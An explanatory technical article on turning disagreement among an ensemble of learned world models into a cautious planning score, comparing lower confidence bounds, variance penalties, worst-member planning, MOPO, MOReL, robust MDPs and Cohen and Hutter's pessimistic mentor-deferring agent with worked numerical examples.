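# Turning the disagreement of an ensemble of world models into a cautious planning objective

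## Planning with several learned models of the world

In model-based planning, an agent predicts the outcomes of many possible courses of action and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. The predictions come from a model of the environment. A programmer can write this model as rules for a board game, but for most physical tasks the agent has to learn it from data, and a learned model is wrong in places. Some agents therefore train several models on the same task and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a prediction may be unreliable.

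A planner needs one number per plan, but several models give several numbers. There are four cautious ways to combine them. The lower confidence bound and the variance penalty both subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average prediction. Planning against the worst model uses only the lowest prediction, and conditional value at risk averages the worst few outcomes.

### World models, rollouts and returns

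A world model takes the current state of the environment and an action, and predicts the next state and often the reward. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), gives this as the narrow definition from reinforcement learning; other researchers also apply the term to general-purpose simulators. The state can be a short list of positions and speeds, or something harder for a person to read. In *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a robot world model from Meta with up to 8 billion parameters, the state is a grid of features that a fixed vision network computes from camera images.

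Such a model predicts one step at a time. To look further ahead, the planner feeds the predicted state back in with the next action, and repeats this for H steps. The imagined trajectory is called a rollout, and the total reward along it is its return. (Many authors discount later rewards, which changes nothing below.) RoboJEPA has no explicit reward and plans towards a picture of the finished task. Its planner looks for the actions whose last predicted features are closest to those of the picture. The negative of this distance can serve as the return, so higher is still better.

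### How a sampling planner works

Nobody can try every possible sequence of actions, so planners sample. A common procedure is the cross-entropy method, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used to control a robot arm:

1. Draw many action sequences at random from a normal distribution.
2. Run each one through the world model and score the result.
3. Keep the best-scoring sequences and move the distribution's mean and variance to fit them.
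4. Repeat for several rounds, then take the mean of the final distribution as the plan.
5. Execute only the first action, look at where the robot now is, and start again.

Their planner drew about 800 sequences in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per robot action. Step 5 matters for safety as well as accuracy. Each new plan starts from an observed state rather than a predicted one, so the agent has a chance to recover from a bad plan if the first action did no lasting harm.

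### Why search favours plans that the model overrates

A plan can score highest because it is good or because the model overestimates it. The planner cannot distinguish these cases, and the second becomes more common as it compares more plans. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysis in general. In its example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the expected disappointment grows to about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

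Suppose that every candidate plan would truly earn 10 and that the model's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest predicted return averages 11.7 among three candidates, about 14 among 30, and nearly 16 among 300, but the chosen plan still earns 10. Suppose there is also one better plan, which would earn 12 and which the model predicts exactly. A planner that picks the highest prediction chooses this plan about six times in ten when there are three others. With 300 others it practically never does, so searching more widely makes the decision worse, because at least one of the others almost always has an error large enough to push its prediction above 12.

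Model exploitation occurs when the planner chooses a plan because the model overrates it. The cross-entropy method can make this worse, since each round samples candidates around the best-scoring ones from the previous round. If those scored well because of model error, the search moves further into the region where the model overrates plans.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested published world models by executing the planner's current plan after every round of search. In one task, called Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. With 300 candidate plans per round, the success rate on 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. At round 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85% as large as the predicted difference; at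 round 20, it was 44% as large.

The main cause on Wall was a fault in the training data. The stored positions moved half as far per action as the agent did in the images, so the model underestimated the effect of actions and the search settled on actions that were too large. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Replanning also repaired much of the damage on Wall, where success reached 88% with ten-round searches and a second plan.

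In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must learn a policy from a fixed dataset, without further trials that could reveal its model's errors. Zidan and colleagues say that exploitation of these errors is particularly dangerous in this setting. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy "exploitative" when the model significantly overestimates its return. They found such policies by training policies in the model without a penalty and then running them in the real simulator.

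### Training an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of N world models, called members, that learn the same task separately. The members must differ, because agreement between identical models would carry no information. They usually differ in their random initial weights, the order of their training data, and the data themselves. To vary the data, each member trains on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the original dataset and equal to it in size. Each sample contains about 63% of the original's distinct data points.

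Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that random starting weights and shuffled data were enough, and that resampling made results worse. They used five members by default. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), the best-known early planner with an ensemble, also had five members but did use resampling. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*.

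Members tend to agree near the data because training pushes all of them towards the same observed outcomes. Far from the data, training does not determine their predictions, which then depend on arbitrary factors such as each member's starting weights. The spread, meaning the standard deviation of the members' predictions, therefore tends to be wide where data were thin. Members can still agree far from the data, because training does not push them apart there, and an error that all of them share produces no spread.

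Ensemble disagreement tracks prediction error well enough to be useful in some settings. Lu and colleagues added each member's noise estimate to the disagreement and compared the result with the true prediction error on two simulated robots. On data from policies that the models had not trained on, the rank correlation was 0.82 for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and 0.79 for Hopper, a one-legged one. Along the paths of exploitative policies, which are the main concern in planning, it stayed at 0.79 for Hopper but dropped to 0.61 for HalfCheetah. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 61% by penalising disagreement among five predictors, although a consistency check that needs no ensemble reached 76%.

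### Two kinds of uncertainty

Predictions can vary because of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, such as the fall of a die, and remains however much data the agent collects. The line between them depends partly on what the model can observe. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, point out that a quantity a model cannot infer from its inputs behaves like noise for that model, even if it is knowable in principle. One of their examples is an unseen shove to an object.

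In PETS the two kinds have separate places. Each member predicts a probability distribution over next states, whose width represents aleatoric uncertainty, while disagreement among members represents epistemic uncertainty. When every rollout stays inside one member from start to finish, the two can be separated afterwards: the variance among rollouts of the same member is aleatoric, and the variance among the members' averages is epistemic. (PETS also had a variant that draws a new member at each step.)

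Take two members with two rollouts each. For one plan, both members return 8 and 12. For another, the first member returns 8 twice and the second returns 12 twice. Pooled, the two plans have the same four returns, 8, 8, 12 and 12, with the same variance of 4. For the first plan all of that variance lies within the members, who agree that the plan is a gamble averaging 10. For the second it all lies between them: each predicts a certain result, and they cannot both be right. Any rule that works on the pooled list gives these two plans the same score. (With so few rollouts from a truly random model, the members' averages would also differ by luck, so in practice the separation is only approximate.)

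### From many returns to one score

Suppose that a planner runs a plan M times inside each of N members. Write R(i, j) for the return of rollout j in member i. The planner then has N × M returns, and each member has an average:

m(i) = [R(i, 1) + R(i, 2) + … + R(i, M)] / M

An aggregation rule turns these numbers into a single score that the planner uses to rank its candidates. It can use either the N averages or the full list of returns. PETS used 20 rollouts per plan across its five members, which is four per member if they are split evenly. If the members are deterministic, as RoboJEPA is, repeating a fixed action sequence gives the same return, so one rollout per member is enough and the averages are the same as the returns.

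The simplest rule, used in PETS, is to score each plan by the mean of all its predicted returns. This offers some protection against exploitation because independent errors partly cancel. In the earlier example, averaging five members with independent errors cuts the standard deviation of the error from 2 to about 0.9, and the highest predicted return among the 300 plans falls from nearly 16 to 12.6. However, the better plan, whose true return is 12, still loses about 98% of the time.

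The mean is not pessimistic either. Disagreement does not lower a plan's score, so two plans with the same average rank equally even if the members agree about one and differ widely about the other. PETS still matched a strong model-free method in fewer than 100 trials on each of four simulated control tasks. But Chua and colleagues retrained the members after every trial, so when a plan did worse than predicted, the new data made the agent less likely to repeat it. An agent cannot rely on this correction if it has only a fixed dataset or if its first failure would be unacceptable.

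Four plans make the differences between aggregation rules easy to compare. Each entry below is one member's average return for the plan.

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 13 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 13 |
| D | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 21 | 13 |

All five members predict the same modest result for plan A. Their predictions for B are evenly spread. For C, four members predict 15 and the fifth predicts a poor result, while for D, four predict 11 and the fifth predicts something far better. B, C and D all have a mean of 13, so a planner that averages the predictions ranks them equally and prefers any of them to A. A cautious agent might well want to distinguish C from D, since the outlying prediction is bad for C and good for D.

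Plans A and D also provide a different kind of test. All five members rate D above A, four of them by 1 and the fifth by 11. D is therefore the better choice whichever member is right, and a rule that scores A higher contradicts all five.

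## Lower confidence bounds and variance penalties

The lower confidence bound and the variance penalty both need two numbers: the mean of the members' averages, written m̄, and their spread, written s, where

s² = [(m(1) − m̄)² + (m(2) − m̄)² + … + (m(N) − m̄)²] / N

The lower confidence bound (LCB) subtracts a multiple of the spread, and the variance penalty subtracts a multiple of its square:

LCB = m̄ − k × s

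Variance-penalised score = m̄ − w × s²

The designer chooses the positive constants k and w. If its constant were zero, either rule would reduce to the mean. For plan D, four predictions lie 2 below the mean and one lies 8 above it. The squared distances are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 64, so the variance is 16 and the spread is 4. With k = 1 and w = 0.25, the four plans score as follows.

| Plan | Mean | Spread | Variance | LCB | Variance-penalised score |
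|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 13 | 2.83 | 8 | 10.17 | 11 |
| C | 13 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 13 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 9 |

Both rules rank B first and put C and D below A. They also tie C with D.

The LCB takes its name from statistics. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, uses confidence intervals to motivate combining a mean with a standard deviation. If the true return followed a normal distribution with the members' mean and spread, it would exceed the LCB with probability 84% at k = 1 and 98% at k = 2. The spread of five neural networks doesn't guarantee these probabilities, so in practice k has to be tuned. A textbook confidence interval for a mean uses the standard error, s/√N, which shrinks as N grows. The LCB uses s itself because adding members trained on the same data does not keep bringing their average closer to the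 truth.

### Good surprises count as bad

Every member predicts a higher value for D than for A, yet D scores 9 and A scores 10. This happens because the formula for s² squares each deviation, which removes its sign. If the fifth member predicted 11 for D, like the other four, D would score 11 under both rules. Raising that prediction to 21 adds 2 to the mean but 4 to the spread, so the score drops to 9.

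The missing property is monotonicity, which means that if every member rates one plan at least as high as another, the first plan's score is at least as high too. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) lists mean with standard deviation and mean with variance among the measures that lack it. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) makes the same point about using variance to measure risk when choosing investments. Royset gives an example much like C and D, in which two decisions have possible costs that are mirror images. Their means and standard deviations are equal, so the rule scores them equally, although the worst possible cost is 1 for one decision and 1/3 for the other.

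How easily this failure occurs depends on the constants. Raising one member's prediction lowers the LCB once that prediction is more than s/k above the mean. Among five numbers, none can be more than 2s above their mean, so a five-member LCB is always monotone when k is at most 0.5. (For N members, the limit on k is 1/√(N − 1).) With the variance penalty, raising one member's prediction lowers the score once that prediction is more than 1/(2w) above the mean, which is only 2 points at w = 0.25. No positive w prevents this, because a high enough prediction always exceeds the threshold.

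A good reply to this objection is that the planner finds plan D by searching. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes how the search keeps returning to action sequences that the model's errors make look better than they are. A lone 21 among four 11s may well be such an error, and it still raises D's mean by 2 points.

But this reply justifies only ignoring the 21, and without it D is still worth about 11, which beats A. Preferring A requires the stronger assumption that wide disagreement shows the plan has left the region the data covers, where the true return may be lower than all five predictions. That assumption is an empirical one. If the true return usually lies between the lowest and highest predictions, rejecting D is a mistake. If all members become unreliable together where they disagree, the penalty on D is a reasonable precaution, though its size has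 little to do with how far below 11 the true return might be.

An alternative is to count only the deviations below the mean. With the same division by N and a multiplier of 1, A to D score 10, 11, 9.4 and 11.2. This separates C from D and ranks D above A. It also ranks D first, so a planner that had found D through one member's error would choose it.

### Units and the size of the disagreement

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by ten. The task is the same, so a sensible rule should rank the plans as before. The mean and the spread both grow tenfold, so the LCB scores for A, B, C and D are 100, 101.7, 90 and 90, and B still wins. But the variance grows a hundredfold. With w still at 0.25, the variance penalty gives B a score of 130 − 200 = −70 and C and D a score of −270, so the planner chooses A. To undo the change, the designer has to divide w by ten.

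k is dimensionless, whereas w has units of 1/return. A value of w tuned on one task will therefore suit another only if the returns are of similar size, and returns usually grow with plan length.

The two rules also treat small and large disagreement differently. With k = 1 and w = 0.25, they subtract the same amount at a spread of 4, which is why C and D score 9 under both. At a spread of 1, the LCB subtracts 1 point and the variance penalty subtracts 0.25. At a spread of 8, they subtract 8 and 16. A planner with a variance penalty therefore behaves almost like one that uses the mean when the members roughly agree, but penalizes larger disagreement much more heavily. This makes it more sensitive to a single extreme prediction. Whether the LCB or the variance penalty tracks real model error better has to be tested experimentally.

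### Deriving the variance penalty from a utility function

The variance penalty can look arbitrary, but it follows from a standard model of risk aversion. Let the utility of a return R be −exp(−aR), where a > 0 sets the degree of caution. Each extra point of return then adds less utility than the one before. To express the average utility as a return again, take the certain return that would have the same utility:

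Score = −(1/a) × ln E[exp(−aR)]

Here E stands for the average over the possible values of R. If R is normal with mean μ and variance σ², that average equals exp(−aμ + a²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by −a leaves

Score = μ − (a/2) × σ²

This is exactly the variance penalty with w = a/2. For other distributions, further terms follow:

Score = μ − (a/2) × σ² + (a²/6) × μ₃ − …

The quantity μ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. Unlike the variance, it can be negative. It is +96 for plan D and −96 for plan C. The variance penalty omits this term, so it does not distinguish the two plans.

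In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) applied exponential utility to uncertainty about the model. They computed the expected return within each candidate model, then averaged the exponentials of these expected returns over models, so the objective included only epistemic uncertainty. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses the same formula with the returns of individual trajectories, so its objective also includes the randomness of the environment.

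For a = 0.5, which corresponds to w = 0.25, the exact formula scores plans A to D at 10, 11.3, 8.2 and 11.4. D beats A, as monotonicity requires, so the failure on D comes from the approximation and not from risk aversion. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) states that the approximation holds when the risk parameter times the variance is small, but for D that product is 8. With five members, the exact score takes only five exponentials and a logarithm to compute, and it approaches the lowest prediction as a grows. But it ranks D slightly above B, so it does not protect against an isolated overestimate.

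Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's experiments are little help in choosing a. On a small grid, cautious and neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, the agent with the weakest risk aversion was overly cautious, while two agents with risk aversion ten and a hundred times stronger behaved much like an ordinary learner.

### Disagreement about states, rewards or returns

So far the spread has been that of the members' returns, which puts the penalty in the same unit as the mean. Members can also disagree about the reward of a single step or about the next state. Many methods use states, because that is what the networks predict directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form as a penalised reward:

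r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

In this formula, s is a state, a is an action, and u is some measure of the model's uncertainty there. If u is in metres, λ has to convert metres into reward, and one constant can do this only roughly. A disagreement of two centimetres about the position of a robot's gripper may not matter in empty space, but next to a glass it may determine whether the gripper hits the glass. Ensemble members can also disagree about states but agree about the return, for example when they predict different but equally long routes to the goal.

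The components of a state can also differ in units from one another, as positions, angles and speeds do. *WIMLE* (2026) mixes these units when it averages the standard deviations of the predicted reward and of every component of the next state. It uses the average to give uncertain predictions less weight in training rather than subtracting it from a return, so it does not have to convert the average into reward. In a latent world model, the components of a state are features that a network has learned, and they have no physical units.

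### MOPO's lower bound on the true return

The best-known attempt to justify the conversion comes from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, a method for offline reinforcement learning. They asked how large a penalty must be to ensure that the penalised return in the model never exceeds the true return. Their argument uses the true value of a state, V, which is the return a policy would really earn from that state onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.

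1. At each step of a rollout in the model, compare the average V of the predicted next states with the average V of the real next states. The difference is the gap G for that state and action.
2. Start from a rollout in the real environment and replace its steps by model steps, one at a time. Each replacement changes the expected return by one gap, and everything else cancels. The model's return therefore exceeds the true return by exactly γ times the discounted sum of the gaps along the model's own rollouts.
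3. V is unknown, so replace each gap by an upper limit, c × d, where d is the distance between the predicted and the real distribution of next states and c limits how much V can differ between states.
4. Suppose that u(s, a) is at least as large as d for every state and action. Subtracting λ × u from each reward, with λ = γ × c, then gives a return that is at most the true one.

The constant c in step 3 converts from states to returns, and Yu and colleagues offer two versions. The first assumes only that rewards have a maximum size. If that maximum is 1 and γ = 0.99, V can be at most 100, so c is 100 and λ is 99. This version measures model error by total variation, which is larger the less two distributions overlap. If both the model and the environment are deterministic, total variation takes its largest value for any error, however small, so this version treats small and large errors the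 same.

The other version assumes that V changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between states. If this limit is 50 points per metre, a prediction that is wrong by two centimetres can shift V by at most 1 point, and the penalty for that step is 0.99. This version is much more useful, but the paper calls its assumption "generally impossible to verify" in its setting.

In both versions, the penalty is proportional to the error, not its square. The theorem therefore supports a penalty that grows linearly with the ensemble's spread, as the LCB's does, provided that the spread is proportional to the true error.

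Maximising this lower bound also guarantees that the resulting policy's return is at least that of any other policy, minus 2λ times the other policy's total estimated error. One λ accounts for the penalty, and the other for the model possibly underestimating the other policy's return. The policy that collected the data should have a small total error because the model was trained on that data, so the new policy should do about as well or better.

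All of this depends on step 4, which the implemented method does not satisfy. Lu and colleagues call this a "breakdown between theory and practice". Yu and colleagues set u to the largest noise level that any member predicts for its own next state. They say that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and leave λ for the user to tune. The estimator also does not measure disagreement. Two members could predict positions a metre apart, each with an expected noise of one centimetre, and the penalty would reflect only the centimetre. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that methods of this type typically estimate u from ensemble disagreement, which is true of several successors but not of Yu and colleagues' original method.

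*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a provably correct penalty would have to be on the order of the largest possible value outside the data, which is 100 in the example above. A single step outside the data would then subtract about as much as the agent could ever earn, so the graded penalty would in effect prohibit such steps.

The heuristic still worked. MOPO scored higher than the same kind of model-based learner without a penalty on eleven of twelve simulated-robot datasets from the D4RL benchmark, though its scores often varied widely between runs. In another task, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, although the data showed it only running straight ahead. MOPO's average return was 2,531, compared with 14 without the penalty and 2,312 for the best trajectory in the data. Penalising the model's noise estimate therefore helped in these tests,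 but the results do not show that the penalised return was a lower bound.

### MOReL's cut-off

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, chose outright prohibition. Their method divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's predicted distribution is guaranteed to be within α of the true one. Rewards are unchanged while a rollout stays among known pairs. When it reaches an unknown pair, the model moves the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it cannot leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, being in HALT is worth −100, which is the worst possible return if no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value.

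The theorem again bounds the true return from below, up to an error term that depends on α. For γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this term is 19,800 × α. To keep it below one point, α must be about 0.00005 or less, which is far more accuracy than anyone can guarantee for a neural network in a robot's state space. The theorem also quantifies how much value a good policy loses in the pessimistic model. The loss is larger the sooner the policy would reach an unknown pair.

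In practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four models and called a state-action pair unknown if the largest distance between any two predicted next states exceeded a tuned threshold. Unlike MOPO's penalty, this distance actually measures disagreement between the models. It also doesn't have to be converted into reward, since it only determines whether the rollout continues. The disadvantage is that the policy isn't penalized for any disagreement below the threshold, but the rollout ends as soon as disagreement exceeds it. Yu and colleagues argue that a graded penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

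Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64 for MOReL and 37 for MOPO on the twelve D4RL datasets. MOReL scored higher on all eight datasets for Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, while MOPO scored higher on all four for HalfCheetah. The methods also differ in how they train the policy, so these scores cannot show whether a cut-off is better than a graded penalty. Comparing MOReL with the same approach without the cut-off gives clearer evidence. When the cut-off was removed, performance on three of four robots rose at first and then fell after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. MOReL's performance rose almost steadily, and its return in the pessimistic model never greatly exceeded its real return.

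### Penalties inside a planner

MOPO and MOReL train a policy, but a sampling planner can use the same idea by changing only how it scores candidates. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, did this with the cross-entropy planner from PETS. They ran each action sequence through several ensemble members, measured the variance of the predicted states at every step, and subtracted β times the average variance from the predicted return. Each round therefore moves the search away from states where the members disagree.

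Dividing each variance by its usual size for that state component and number of steps ahead removes the units. An ordinary plan then has an uncertainty of about 1, and β is the amount of return the designer will give up to reduce the uncertainty by 1. The division also keeps the planner from penalising predictions merely for being further ahead. It does not show whether the disagreement affects the return, and β still has to suit the scale of the rewards.

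They tested the planner on Cartpole, in which a moving cart must balance a pole. The training data contained no states with the pole tilted more than 6° to one side. The penalised planner spent less time in this missing region than the original, although it was not explicitly told to avoid it. It also earned less reward, and β controlled this trade-off. The test used three random seeds and a gap in the data that the experimenters had created themselves, so it shows only that the mechanism works under favourable conditions.

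Whether disagreement should lower a plan's score depends on how the plan will be used. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the variance of predicted states from the score when the agent generates imagined data for training its policy. When the agent acts in the real environment, *COPlanner* adds the variance instead, so that the agent visits promising but uncertain states and collects data the model lacks.

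*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a latent-space planner. An encoder turns the observation into a list of learned features. Four dynamics networks each roll the features forward under the candidate actions, and two value networks estimate the return from the last predicted state onwards. Each pairing of a dynamics network with a value network gives one estimate of the whole return, eight in all, so the spread is already in units of return. The score is the mean minus β times the standard error. With β = 10 and eight estimates, this equals an LCB with k of about 3.5. Evers, Meo and colleagues acknowledge that the eight estimates are not independent. The networks also share one encoder and one reward predictor, and errors in either may produce no disagreement.

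When the agent acts, this planner uses the plain mean, because the real outcome will correct an overrated plan. It applies the penalty only when it revisits stored states to produce examples for a policy network to imitate. The agent never executes those plans, so an error in them could persist. Of eight tasks, the penalty helped only on the three in which an episode can end early, for instance because a humanoid robot falls. A plausible reason is that an overrated plan does more harm when a fall forfeits all later reward. On a walking task, β = 10 did best of the five values tested, and β = 30 still did better than no penalty.

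A planner can also adjust the penalty according to how the current disagreement compares with its recent average. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) uses a penalty of η × u, where u is the disagreement among value estimates at the end of the rollout. The factor η is near zero when u is well below its recent average, half its maximum when u equals the average, and close to its fixed maximum when u is well above it. Small disagreements therefore add little penalty, as with a variance penalty, while very large ones add a fixed multiple of u, as with the LCB. If all rewards grow tenfold, u and its recent average do too, so η and the ranking of plans stay the same.

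## Planning against the worst member of the ensemble

The worst-member rule scores a plan by the lowest value that any member predicts for it:

Score = min[m(1), m(2), …, m(N)]

The planner then chooses the plan with the highest score.

| Plan | Mean | LCB (k = 1) | Worst member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 13 | 10.17 | 9 |
| C | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 13 | 9 | 11 |

The rule picks D, which both the LCB and the variance penalty rank below A. Raising one member's prediction cannot lower the minimum, so the rule is monotone. It also has no constant to tune, and multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking unchanged.

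Because the score uses only the lowest prediction, a single prediction of 5 puts Plan C last, and it would score the same if all five members predicted 5. Plan B ranks below A because one member predicts 9 for it, although the other four put B ahead by 1 to 7 points. Adding members to the ensemble can lower a plan's score but never raise it.

Scoring each plan by its lowest prediction can be a strong defence against model exploitation. In the earlier example of one correctly predicted better plan among 300 others, a planner that averages the predictions of five members chooses the better plan about 2% of the time. A planner that uses the lowest prediction chooses it 97% of the time, because another plan can win only if all five members overrate it by more than 2 points. That happens for about one plan in 10,000.

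Most of this advantage depends on the members agreeing about the better plan. If their errors are as large on that plan as on the others, the worst-member rule picks it about 15% of the time, compared with about 27% for averaging. The rule steers the planner away from plans on which the members disagree, but it is a poor way to choose among equally uncertain plans.

### The guarantee and its premise

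If the true environment is one of the models considered, a plan's true expected return is at least the lowest expected return that any of them predicts, because the true value is itself one of the predictions. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) give the probabilistic version in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*. If the set of models contains the true one with probability 1 − δ, the bound holds with at least that probability.

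The bound covers every plan at once, so searching through more plans does not weaken it. A bound that holds for each plan separately with probability 98% is much less useful to a planner, because it would fail for about six plans in 300 and the search would tend to pick one of those.

A handful of neural networks does not meet the premise. Each network is one of an enormous number of functions that would fit the data about equally well, and none of the networks will match the true environment exactly. For a single plan, it would be enough for at least one member not to overrate it. But the planner searches for the plan with the highest minimum, and a plan can have a high minimum because every member overrates it. Members that share training data and architecture can easily make the same mistake.

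In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) treat an ensemble of N models as a rough approximation to a probability distribution over possible environments, giving each model weight 1/N. They consider five models too few for long rollouts, in which small errors compound, and use 100.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) apply the rule in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* to an agent that has a limited budget for costs such as damage. Several networks predict the future cost of each candidate action, and a safety check compares the highest prediction with the remaining budget. If the prediction exceeds the budget by x, the check multiplies the action's weight by exp(−x), so an action that is 1 unit over budget keeps 37% of its weight. Kwon and colleagues reduce the weight instead of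 banning the action because the estimate comes from learned models, and they call it "a soft risk signal rather than a hard certificate". In their tests, the agent with the check earned more reward than a strong baseline on four of five benchmarks, with equal or lower cost on all five.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The worst-member rule is a simple case of a well-studied problem. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of probabilities with a collection of candidates, the uncertainty set U. The agent looks for the policy π that does best under the least favourable candidate P:

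max over π of [min over P in U of J(π, P)]

Here J(π, P) is the expected return of π when P describes the environment. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) relates the problem to a two-player game in which the agent chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the environment. An ensemble is an uncertainty set of N models.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding the best policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state independently. The agent can then work backwards from later states to earlier ones, taking the minimum over the opponent's choices at each state.

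This assumption adds further pessimism. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) points out that rectangular sets rule out any relation between the probabilities in different states, although in many applications these probabilities depend on the same underlying factors. Suppose a robot does not know whether a floor is slippery. A rectangular opponent can make the floor slippery wherever the robot needs to brake and rough wherever it needs to slide a box. An ensemble can avoid this because each member models the whole floor. A sampling planner can run the plan from start to finish in each of the N members and take the lowest return.

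A common objection to robust planning is that it considers only the worst model and ignores how likely that model is. If every member predicts 6 for a plan, the rule ranks that plan above C, even though four members in five predict 15 for C. Abate and colleagues add that the environment is usually not an opponent. The wind around a drone does not depend on how the drone flies, so preparing only for the worst wind may be too cautious.

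In their example, the worst case does not even distinguish a good policy from a bad one. An agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per step, from which it falls back half the time. One action gets it there with probability p and the other with probability 2p, where p is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case p is 0, so neither action ever leads to a reward and all policies are equal under the robust criterion. For any other p, the second action is better. With a discount factor of 0.9 and p = 0.1, the expected return is 1.4 for the first action and 2.5 for the second.

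Abate and colleagues propose a tie-breaker for policies that share the best worst case. The agent chooses one that is not dominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every model and better in some. If a fifth plan scored 11 in all five models, it would tie with D, and the tie-breaker would choose D. The tie-breaker does not lower the worst-case score, but it applies only to exact ties, so it does not help C.

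Guo and colleagues raise a further problem with choosing the uncertainty set. Suppose there are 100 equally likely models and the designer wants to ignore the worst five. The worst five depend on the policy, since a slippery floor is bad for a fast policy but harmless for a slow one. If the designer chooses in advance which 95 models to keep, the chosen policy may do well in all five omitted models. The planner then still guards against the worst of all 100 models, and is more pessimistic than the designer intended.

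### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take the probability of each model into account by dropping the least likely ones. Their agent is an idealised Bayesian learner. It starts with a prior probability for each of a countable, possibly infinite, class of world models, and updates these probabilities after every observation. At each step it does the following:

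1. Rank the world models by their current probability.
2. Keep models from the top of the list until their total probability exceeds β, for example 0.95.
3. Find the policy whose lowest expected return among these models is highest. Call that return the pessimistic value.
4. Decide whether to follow this policy or let a mentor choose the action.

Changing β can change which of the four plans the agent chooses. Suppose members 1 to 4 each have probability 0.24 and member 5 has probability 0.04. With β = 0.95, the first four have enough total probability, so the agent drops member 5. Plans A to D then score 10, 9, 15 and 11, and the agent chooses C. With β = 0.97, the agent has to keep member 5, so C's score falls back to 5 and the agent chooses D. Once the agent has decided which members to keep, their probabilities no longer affect the scores. An ordinary ensemble also gives all its members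 equal weight, so the agent has no basis for dropping one rather than another.

The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. It shows the agent what else is possible, since an agent this cautious would otherwise have little reason to try anything new. To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and computes the reward that mentor would get in that world. It defers if the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

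The main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For such an event E, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor having chosen the action, is at most

(1 − β) / w(E)

where w(E) is the prior probability of one particular world model, the doomed copy of the true environment. The proof runs as follows.

1. The doomed copy behaves exactly like the true environment until E happens. From then on, the reward is zero forever.
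2. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio between their probabilities.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the doomed copy is always among the models the agent keeps. Any policy that would now cause E therefore has a pessimistic value of zero.
4. The agent prefers any policy with a positive pessimistic value. If there is none, it defers to the mentor.
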